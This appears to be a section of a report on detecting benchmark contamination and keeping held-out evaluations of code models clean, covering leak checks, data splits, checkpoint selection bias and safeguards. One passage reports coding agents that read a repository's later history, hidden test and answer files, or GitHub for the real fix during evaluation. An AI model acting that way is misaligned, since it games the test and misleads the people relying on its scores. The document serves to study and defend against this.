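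Even when difficulty is controlled for, a level score over time doesn't prove that the training data was clean. A new contest may reuse an old problem, and a later round of fine-tuning may have included problems from after the published cutoff. Semantic duplicates are even harder to notice. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reworded MBPP problems, its score rose almost as much on the unseen half of the benchmark as on the seen half. If the same is true of contest problems, a model trained on reworded old problems would also improve on new ones, and its score would hardly fall at the cutoff. The score on new problems would still be a fair measure of the model's performance on new contests, but it wouldn't show where the skill came from.

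### Tests on problems that are not yet public

A model's developer knows the true cutoff dates and can search the training data, so it can run much stronger checks than an outsider can. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested its o1 and o3 models on top-division Codeforces contests from December 2023 and from 2024, chosen because they took place after the cutoff for both pretraining and RL. It then compared the test problems with the training data by embedding similarity, which could catch a recycled problem that the date check would miss. The paper gives no similarity threshold or number of matches, so readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement on that step.

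OpenAI also entered a specialised version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where it competed live under the same conditions as the human contestants and scored 213 points out of 600. The later o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, but only in a retrospective test. This version of o3 had more recent training data, so OpenAI relied on its cutoff date and a search of the training set to check that it had not seen the problems, which was unnecessary for the live contest.

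*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* describes a similar test by NVIDIA researchers at IOI 2026. They ran their system on the problems before the organisers released them to the public, with the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The system scored 535.4 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI didn't supervise it.

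A prospective test like this removes any doubt about copies of the test problems, because there were none to train on, though a live contest could still include an old problem with a new story. The test also prevents developers from tuning their system to it. The NVIDIA team had removed the IOI 2025 problems from its training data but used them to choose its methods, so its 2025 scores are less trustworthy than its 2026 score.

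An olympiad is limited as a measure of what fine-tuning adds because it has only six problems and scores a whole system, which makes many attempts and uses the judge's feedback. On IOI 2025, such feedback raised the score of NVIDIA's largest general model from 304 points with a single attempt to 502. To measure the gain from fine-tuning, evaluators would have to run the base and fine-tuned models on the same new contests, count one program per attempt, and pool the results of many contests.

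### Why dates protect utility tasks less

A contest problem's date usually shows when its text and solutions first became available. Utility tasks rarely have a comparable date. BigCodeBench's release date limits when exact copies of its tasks could have entered training data, but it doesn't rule out duplicates that programmers wrote independently years earlier. Even a newly written utility task could have such duplicates.

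Evaluators could build tasks around library functions released after the model's training cutoff. These tasks could not have appeared in the training data, but the model would fail many of them only because it had not been trained on the functions. Adding the documentation to the prompt would solve that problem, but the test would then measure how well the model uses documentation as well as how well it programs.

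Date checks protect the in-distribution test set much better than the out-of-distribution one. In a 2025 paper, for example, OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on contest problems dated after both models' training cutoffs. To measure practical software work, it used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public GitHub issues and their published fixes. o3 solved far more of these tasks than o1, which OpenAI took as proof that better reasoning also helps outside contests. A year later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, partly because tasks had leaked into training data.

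### What the model's answers can reveal

Behavioural checks do not require dates, so they can be used on both test sets. Each tests for behaviour that would be unlikely if the problem were new to the model.

| Check | Sign of a leak | Innocent explanation | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut part of the statement | The model solves the full problem anyway | The missing part was easy to guess | Mostly missed |
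| Ask for the reference solution | The model recites it | Short solutions often look alike | Missed |
| Change what the problem asks for | The model solves the original problem | It read carelessly, or the new version is harder | Sometimes found |
| Reword the problem slightly | The answers get much worse | The model barely understood the problem | Missed |
| Add another item from the same set | The model becomes less confident | It has practised similar problems, or the set is very varied | Found, but mixed up with ordinary practice |

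As with scores, it helps to run each check before and after fine-tuning. If signs of contamination appear only afterwards, they probably come from the fine-tuning data.

### Incomplete and altered problems

Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, tried several of these checks on OpenAI's Codex, using 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a practice site for programmers. Codex solved 111 at the first attempt and the other four after a few more tries. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the problem statements.

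| Change to the statement | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output format removed | 100 | 84 |
| Only the first sentence kept, with no task in it | 88 | 33 |
| A different task set | 20 | 3 |

One of the 33 problems began with a sentence about Dr. John Wesley, who has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Given only that sentence, Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, read its input in HackerRank's format, and passed all the tests. When the researchers changed "sum" to "product" in a problem about the sum of a set's elements, Codex still wrote the program for the sum.

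Solving 84 problems without the format is the weakest of these signs, because contest sites follow conventions and a good guess will often be right. A program that matches an unstated task, format and set of comments is much harder to explain by guessing. The study lacks a control. The researchers could have written new problems in HackerRank's style, cut them in the same way, and counted how many Codex solved.

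Their own results suggest that the altered problems also need a control. Codex solved a HumanEval problem about the logical operation XOR but failed when they changed the operation to NAND or XNOR. OpenAI had kept the HumanEval problems out of Codex's training data, so a model can fail on a variant even when it hasn't memorised the original problem, perhaps because the original operation is more common in code.

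Cutting the problem statement short would usually fail to detect training on a semantic duplicate, because the duplicate wouldn't mention Dr. Wesley's spreadsheet. Changing the task is more likely to detect it. A model that has learned to connect this kind of problem with one solution may give that solution to the altered version, however the training example was worded.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

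OpenAI used recitation on a larger scale in early 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and reference fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out as much as possible. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and a second check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much.

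All three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, recalled the fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the corrected line of code when given only the task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original file word for word. Recall this specific is unlikely to be a false alarm, but a model that can't recite a fix may still have learned from it. OpenAI also doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, so the audit doesn't show how many points the leaks add.

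Flawed tasks provided a second kind of evidence. Some SWE-bench tests require a function or parameter name that the problem never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because of flaws like this. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter called `edit_only` and the Django version that might have introduced it. A model could occasionally guess such a name from the surrounding code, but guessing is unlikely to explain 31 successes.

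The flaws also limited what the benchmark could measure. Of the 500 tasks, engineers reviewed 138 that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the 362 tasks they didn't review. The best scores were already at 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too.

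OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had recited a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that it later withdrew this recommendation too, because about 30% of the tasks turned out to be broken. By then the best models had reached 80.3%, so they were passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes came from tests that accept incomplete fixes, and others may have come from lucky guesses or leaks.

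Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, uses the retirement of SWE-bench Verified to argue that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with leakage checks, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be the most useful of these for comparing contest problems and utility tasks, because a gain that disappears on the cleaner subset did not come from transfer.

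### Sensitivity to small changes

If a model has memorised a problem's exact text, a slight change of wording may be enough to break the connection. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks this way. For code-writing problems, they made five rewordings of each statement and arranged them from closest to furthest from the original. For tasks that start from existing code, they renamed more and more of the variables. The model gave three answers at each level, and the researchers measured how closely these resembled the reference answer. If $m_j$ is the average resemblance at level $j$, the problem's sensitivity is the largest fall from one level to the next:

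$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, far above the other models, and Djiré and colleagues read this as possible memorisation. They also note that StarCoder's training data included material from APPS, so the check seems to have detected a real leak. The training data also included material from CodeContests, but the check apparently missed this leak, since StarCoder's sensitivity was much lower on every code-writing benchmark other than APPS.

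High sensitivity doesn't always come from memorisation. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model may also fail on a reworded problem because it never properly understood the original. All the models had relatively high sensitivity scores on MBPP, possibly because it has many duplicates in training data, or because its problem statements are so short that one changed word may matter a lot. Random variation also raises the scores. Even if rewording had no effect, the answers would differ a little from level to level, so the largest fall would usually be above zero.

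Low sensitivity is no more reliable. Researchers have long suspected that Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of security patches, have leaked into training data. Sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns. They also suggest that a model trained on very many copies of an item may learn to tolerate small changes to it.

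The second explanation matters for semantic duplicates. A model trained on five wordings of a problem has already been trained to handle changes in wording, so a sixth is unlikely to lower its score. This check would then give its most reassuring result for semantic duplicates, which text searches also miss.

BigCodeBench was among the 19 benchmarks, but the models had to write tests for its programs instead of solving its tasks. They scored between 0.4 and 0.7 on test-writing benchmarks in general. Those figures can't be compared with the ones for APPS or used to tell whether utility tasks have leaked.

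### Confidence with and without an example

Membership tests use the probabilities a model assigns to a text, rather than the model's answers, to estimate whether the text was in the training data. The simplest version assumes that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. This works poorly on its own, because simple text gets high probabilities whether or not the model has trained on it.

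Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, avoid this problem by using the model as its own standard of comparison. Their test, CoDeC, measures the average log-probability of an item's tokens, then puts another item from the same dataset in front and measures it again. An example of an unfamiliar dataset usually helps the model predict the next item, because it shows the style and format. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may interfere with what it has memorised. The CoDeC score is the share of items on which the model becomes less confident:

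$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\log p(x_i \mid \text{example}) < \log p(x_i)\right]$$

The researchers tested 13 models with public training data. In 99.9% of comparisons between a dataset from the training data and one from after the cutoff, the training dataset had the higher score. Of three older methods, the best reached 89.6% and the simplest 75.7%. These results may partly reflect the choice of datasets, because large training collections differ from recent benchmarks and news in more ways than whether the model saw them in training. A fine-tuning experiment addresses most of this objection, since the score for each dataset rose above 90% when the researchers trained four models on datasets that included new ones.

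They treat a score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because they resemble the training data or because their items vary so much that an example only adds noise. Comparing several models on the same dataset helps identify these cases. About 100 items are enough for a stable score, so the test would work on HumanEval or BigCodeBench's hard tasks.

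Training on related data can raise CoDeC scores, as can training on exact copies. A model fine-tuned on some of MMLU's multiple-choice questions also had high CoDeC scores on the questions it hadn't seen, and training on altered versions of the questions raised the score on the originals. CoDeC can therefore detect semantic duplicates, but it can't distinguish them from legitimate practice on the same kind of problem. A model fine-tuned on contest problems would probably have a CoDeC score close to 100% on new contest problems, so the score wouldn't show whether those problems had leaked.

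The test should be more informative on utility tasks. Fine-tuning on MMLU raised CoDeC scores only slightly for other question-and-answer benchmarks and didn't change the score for a collection of books. If a developer had fine-tuned only on contest tasks, the score for BigCodeBench should likewise rise only slightly. A large rise would suggest that the fine-tuning data contained many utility tasks, and that the gain on utility tasks shouldn't count as transfer. However, BigCodeBench's wide range of libraries could push the score towards 50% even for an uncontaminated model.

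To use CoDeC, evaluators need the probability of every token in the text they supply, which they can compute for open models but often can't get from commercial ones. It's also unclear how well CoDeC works after RL. It was tested on models that had learned to predict the text itself, but in RL a model learns from its own attempts and may never have to predict the problem statement.

### When part of the data is public

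If a developer keeps its full training data secret but names some of the public collections it used, evaluators can search those collections directly. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that does this by comparing benchmark tasks with training tasks, so it can't check the undisclosed data. The tool rewrites all the tasks in a standard layout, uses embeddings to discard clearly unrelated pairs, and has a language model sort the remaining pairs into four grades: functionally identical, nearly identical, shared logic and unrelated.

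On 540 human-labelled pairs, TRACER with GPT-5 reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.91 for the four grades and 0.92 for a simple choice between contaminated and clean. The 0.92 was at least 42% higher than the scores of three earlier methods, including the detector by Yang, Chiang and colleagues. TRACER finds semantic duplicates, but it also counts pairs that share only their main idea, a looser standard than most evaluators would want for marking a problem as seen.

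TRACER's last step drops any pair in which one task is trivial, such as calculating an average or handling a simple list, on the grounds that such tasks are widespread and don't indicate a leak. That is reasonable for judging whether a developer has been careless. But evaluators who want to know whether a utility gain is transfer should leave this step out, because they need to find common exercises that the model has practised hundreds of times.

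Di and colleagues also say that checks based on behaviour often fail to separate contamination from generalisation. Evaluators could measure how often this happens by using models whose training data is public. They could label a benchmark's tasks as seen or unseen with a search like TRACER's, run the behavioural checks without looking at the labels, and count how many seen tasks each check finds and how many unseen tasks it wrongly flags. This would give each check an error rate for utility tasks, which none of these studies provides, before evaluators rely on it for a model whose data is secret.

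## Keeping the split intact during development

Developers can start with clean data and still spoil the comparison during the project. They may put related problems in both the training and test sets, or base so many decisions on the utility score that the model ends up tuned to it.

### Splitting by problem

Suppose a developer has 1,000 accepted solutions to 100 contest problems, ten for each, and randomly puts 700 in the training set and 300 in the test set. The probability that all ten solutions to a problem land in the training set is about $0.7^{10}$, or 3%, so about three problems are entirely in the training set and the other 97 have solutions in both sets. No solution is in both sets, but the model has almost certainly trained on other solutions to every problem in the test set.

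The developer should instead assign whole problems, for example 70 to training and 30 to testing. The test set's sampling error is then that of a sample of 30, however many solutions each problem has.

Related problems also have to stay on the same side of the split. Before splitting, the developer links confirmed duplicates, as well as easy and hard versions of the same problem, and treats each linked group as one unit. Any variant written later goes on the same side as its original. If A duplicates B and B duplicates C, all three belong together, so the links need a strict definition. With a loose one, such chains can join most of a collection into one group.

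*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* describes RL data split by parent problem into 2,847 training problems and 372 validation problems, so that subtasks of one olympiad problem can't fall on both sides. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) removes a similar overlap from an image benchmark that tests whether a model can read handwritten digits at a new angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so each test digit also appears in training at another angle. The paper's version uses different digits for each angle.

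### Choosing by the held-out score

A test set can also lose its value even if no test problem enters the training data. If developers use the utility score to choose a checkpoint, a prompt, a data mixture or a stopping time, it becomes a development score. Matton and colleagues compare choosing models by their HumanEval score to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. They also show how relying on HumanEval alone could mislead developers choosing training data. Adding evol-instruct to a model's fine-tuning data raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but didn't change its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new Python problems they commissioned.

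Part of the problem is luck. Among several equally good checkpoints, the one with the highest score is usually one that got lucky on those tasks. If each checkpoint's score has its own independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $k$ scores is too high on average by

$$\text{bias} = \kappa_k\,\sigma$$

where $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal variables. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 100 it is about 2.5.

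All the checkpoints are scored on the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score and doesn't affect which one scores highest. The only noise that affects the choice is the noise specific to each checkpoint. In the earlier example, 17% of the 400 utility tasks changed from failed to solved or the reverse. If two equally good checkpoints disagree on that many tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, which makes $\sigma$ about 1.5 points.

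| Utility tasks | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | +2.5 points | +4.2 | +6.0 |
| 400 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| 1,140 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +2.2 |

The invented model's transfer gain was 3 points. If its developers had chosen it from 16 checkpoints by its score on those 400 tasks, luck alone could explain nearly all of that gain. The bias is smaller if the checkpoints differ in quality, because part of the chosen checkpoint's lead is real. If their true scores vary as much as the noise does, the bias falls by about 30%. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may also disagree on fewer than 17% of tasks, which makes $\sigma$ smaller.

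The measured gain can also be too low. If developers picked the starting model for its high score on the same tasks, luck inflates the "before" score. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this bias as a safeguard by reusing the old scores when they test an update, which makes it harder for a useless update to pass.

Selecting repeatedly on a small set can inflate the score far more than selecting once. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and school mathematics tasks, keeping a new version whenever it scored better on a fixed set. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the measured gain, although a single estimate was still off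 by about 6 points.

Leaderboards have the same bias, because the model at the top is partly there by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the 79.2% score shared by the top two models was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

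### A separate development set

The remedy is to use some utility tasks for making decisions and reserve others for the final measurement. A developer could divide BigCodeBench by cluster into 340 tasks for development and 800 for the final measurement. With the same rates of change as before, the standard error of the final gain would rise only from 1.2 to 1.5 points.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open project that fine-tuned Llama models and evaluated them on a development suite and an "unseen" suite. For coding, the developers used HumanEval to make development decisions and kept the 148 hard BigCodeBench tasks for the finished models. Afterwards, they ran the earlier checkpoints on those tasks too. The scores are pass@10.

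| Training stage | 8B: HumanEval | 8B: BigCodeBench | 70B: HumanEval | 70B: BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 86.2 | 11.5 | 92.9 | 12.2 |
| Preference tuning | 83.9 | 9.5 | 92.4 | 23.0 |
| RL (final model) | 83.9 | 7.4 | 92.4 | 21.6 |

The paper concludes that the later stages improved coding on the harder unseen benchmark even though HumanEval scores didn't rise. That is true only of the larger model, which went from 18 solved tasks to 32. The smaller one fell from 17 to 11, which could be chance. HumanEval scores fell slightly for both models, so the development score didn't show that they differed on utility tasks.

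A development set of utility tasks removes the luck, but choosing a model with it still adapts the model to the test conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured this effect with image models. Their most extreme case was a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and the right answer changes from one group of pictures to the next. They trained models with 20 different settings. A method designed to ignore such misleading links scored 51.8% when they chose among the models with pictures like the training ones, and 70.2% when they chose with pictures like the test ones. The pictures used for choosing were separate from those used for the final score, so the extra 18 points weren't luck.

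A checkpoint chosen on utility development tasks may really be better at utility tasks, and its final score is a fair estimate of its usefulness. But part of the gain comes from the choice of checkpoint, not from contest training alone. To claim that contest training transfers by itself, developers should choose the checkpoint on contest problems or on a third kind of task. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) similarly reserves a separate set of data only for choosing models. Reporting the utility gain for both the contest-chosen and the utility-chosen checkpoint would show how much the choice contributed.

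### Test failures that become training data

Developers want to fix the failures they see. Suppose a model fails a held-out task about converting time zones in a table, and someone pastes the task into a data generator and asks for 50 similar exercises. Some of the exercises will probably be semantic duplicates of the task, and a text search is unlikely to find them. Even a note that the model is "weak at time zones" steers the next round of training data towards the test.

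Published cases of developers feeding failed test tasks directly into a generator of training data are hard to find, perhaps because developers have little reason to publicise them. Hu and Tang did something similar in their exploratory runs. Each time a model rewrote the instructions, it was given four failures from the same set that was used to decide whether to keep the new version. Hu and Tang recognised this as a flaw and designed a second study to avoid it.

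A benchmark that has guided a model's training data or the choice of checkpoint is no longer a clean test of transfer for that model, even if no test question enters the training data. For financial tasks, NVIDIA compared its training data with the categories of a public finance benchmark and generated questions to fill the gaps. In another part of the same project, it used accuracy on three target benchmarks to guide its choice of a checkpoint for teaching the main model to use image tools. Both are reasonable ways to build a product.

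### Answers within an agent's reach

Coding agents can also find the answers during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about experiments by Zheng and colleagues, lists four ways this happened. In one, the test environment contained the project's full version history, so an agent could list later changes and read the correct fix before writing any code. In another, the agent had access to hidden test files and answer files.

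Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, found a similar problem in its work logs. Agents in 12 runs had used GitHub's command-line tool to look for the real fix. The company now deletes all later history before an agent starts and restricts web access. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, goes further by removing the entire history until scoring and blocking all network access except to approved package registries. When it reran two SWE-bench variants this way, it found a growing gap between the new scores and the standard ones. Superconductor keeps the earlier history because programmers often consult it, and removing it makes the test less realistic.

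Agents with a search tool may find answers without looking for them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of exposure. At the mildest level, links in the search results reveal the benchmark's name or a question's ID. At the second, the agent finds the context of the question, which narrows the search. At the most severe, it finds a page with both the question and the answer.

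Subtracting the model's pre-fine-tuning score doesn't reliably remove these effects. RL on agentic tasks can make a model better at searching files and websites, so it may find more answers after training than before. Short utility tasks avoid the problem if the model has to write the function without any tools.

### Safeguards and their limits

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it fails to prevent |
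|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Copies in crawled data | Independently written duplicates; exposure when evaluators send tasks to a company's model |
| Encrypted files | Crawlers reading the tasks | Users posting decrypted copies |
| Canary string | Accidental training on the benchmark's own files | Training on copies without the string |
| Access log | Unnoticed extra test runs and agent shortcuts | Anything that happens before someone reads the log |
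| Checkpoint rule fixed in advance | Choosing the luckiest checkpoint | Leaked data; repeating the whole project and publishing the best attempt |
| Final set used once | Repeated selection by one team | Chance in the single result; selection among many teams |
| Replacing exposed problems | Recall of old copies | New problems that duplicate old ones |

A canary string is a long random string that benchmark makers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can remove any training document that contains it, and if a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on at least one of the files. But a blog post that discusses a single task won't usually include the string, and neither will a reworded copy. The method also depends on developers choosing to filter.

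Private sets also have drawbacks. Matton and colleagues point out that outsiders can't inspect the failures or check that the tests are correct, so they published LBPP even though they knew it might leak. Such checks matter, given how many faulty tasks OpenAI found in public benchmarks. Keeping a test set private also doesn't remove the effect of luck on scores, and Xu and colleagues stress that the selection bias they describe affects private leaderboards too.

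The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, didn't run their held-out benchmarks until the model was finished, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). They couldn't guarantee the same for the rival models in their tables, which may have had an unfair advantage. They ask all developers to declare which benchmarks they used to make development decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses four held-out benchmarks, of which LBPP is the only one for code. Holding out LBPP kept it from influencing development decisions, but it had already been public for more than a year, so copies could have reached the training data.

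Using the final set once gives an unbiased but sometimes noisy result. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports a live score of 535.4 at IOI 2026. When the team later ran a more standard version of the system five times on the same problems, its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8.

Some projects continuously replace old tasks with new ones. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a pipeline that collects new software tasks from GitHub, both for a benchmark and for a training set of more than 21,000 tasks. For a model trained on that set, the new tasks are unseen but in-distribution. Evaluators have to rerun the starting model on each new batch because the batches may differ in difficulty.

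### What to report

Mehta and colleagues report much of what a reader needs. They fixed the final checkpoint in advance, tuned nothing on a benchmark, and state that the six benchmarks they report are the only ones they ran. They also compared every training task with all six and found no overlap, but they don't explain how they made the comparison, so a reader can't judge whether they would have found a reworded task.

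It's important to name every benchmark because developers can also select among benchmarks. Suppose a model hasn't improved at all, and its developers try ten benchmarks on which the gain has a standard error of 2.1 points. On average, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 3.2 points.

Here is what a full record might look like for the invented contest-trained model.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
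|---|---|
| Training data | 30,000 contest problems from three sites, up to March 2026; 5,000 general coding examples, collected in June 2026 |
| Split | By cluster of duplicate problems |
| Duplicate search | Embeddings, then a judge; 61 training examples matched 36 of the 400 utility tasks |
| Removed | 14 copies of benchmark tasks; 47 common exercises stayed in |
| Choice of checkpoint | Best of 16 on 200 separate contest problems, by a rule fixed before training |
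| Use of the utility set | Once before and once after fine-tuning, without tools or web access |
| Utility gain, all 400 tasks | +3.0 points (standard error 2.1) |
| Utility gain without the 36 suspected tasks | +1.1 points (standard error 2.1) |
| Other benchmarks tried | HumanEval and MBPP, with both scores in an appendix |

The 3-point utility gain on all 400 tasks is a net gain of 12 tasks. Eight of those come from the 36 suspected tasks, which make up only 9% of the set.
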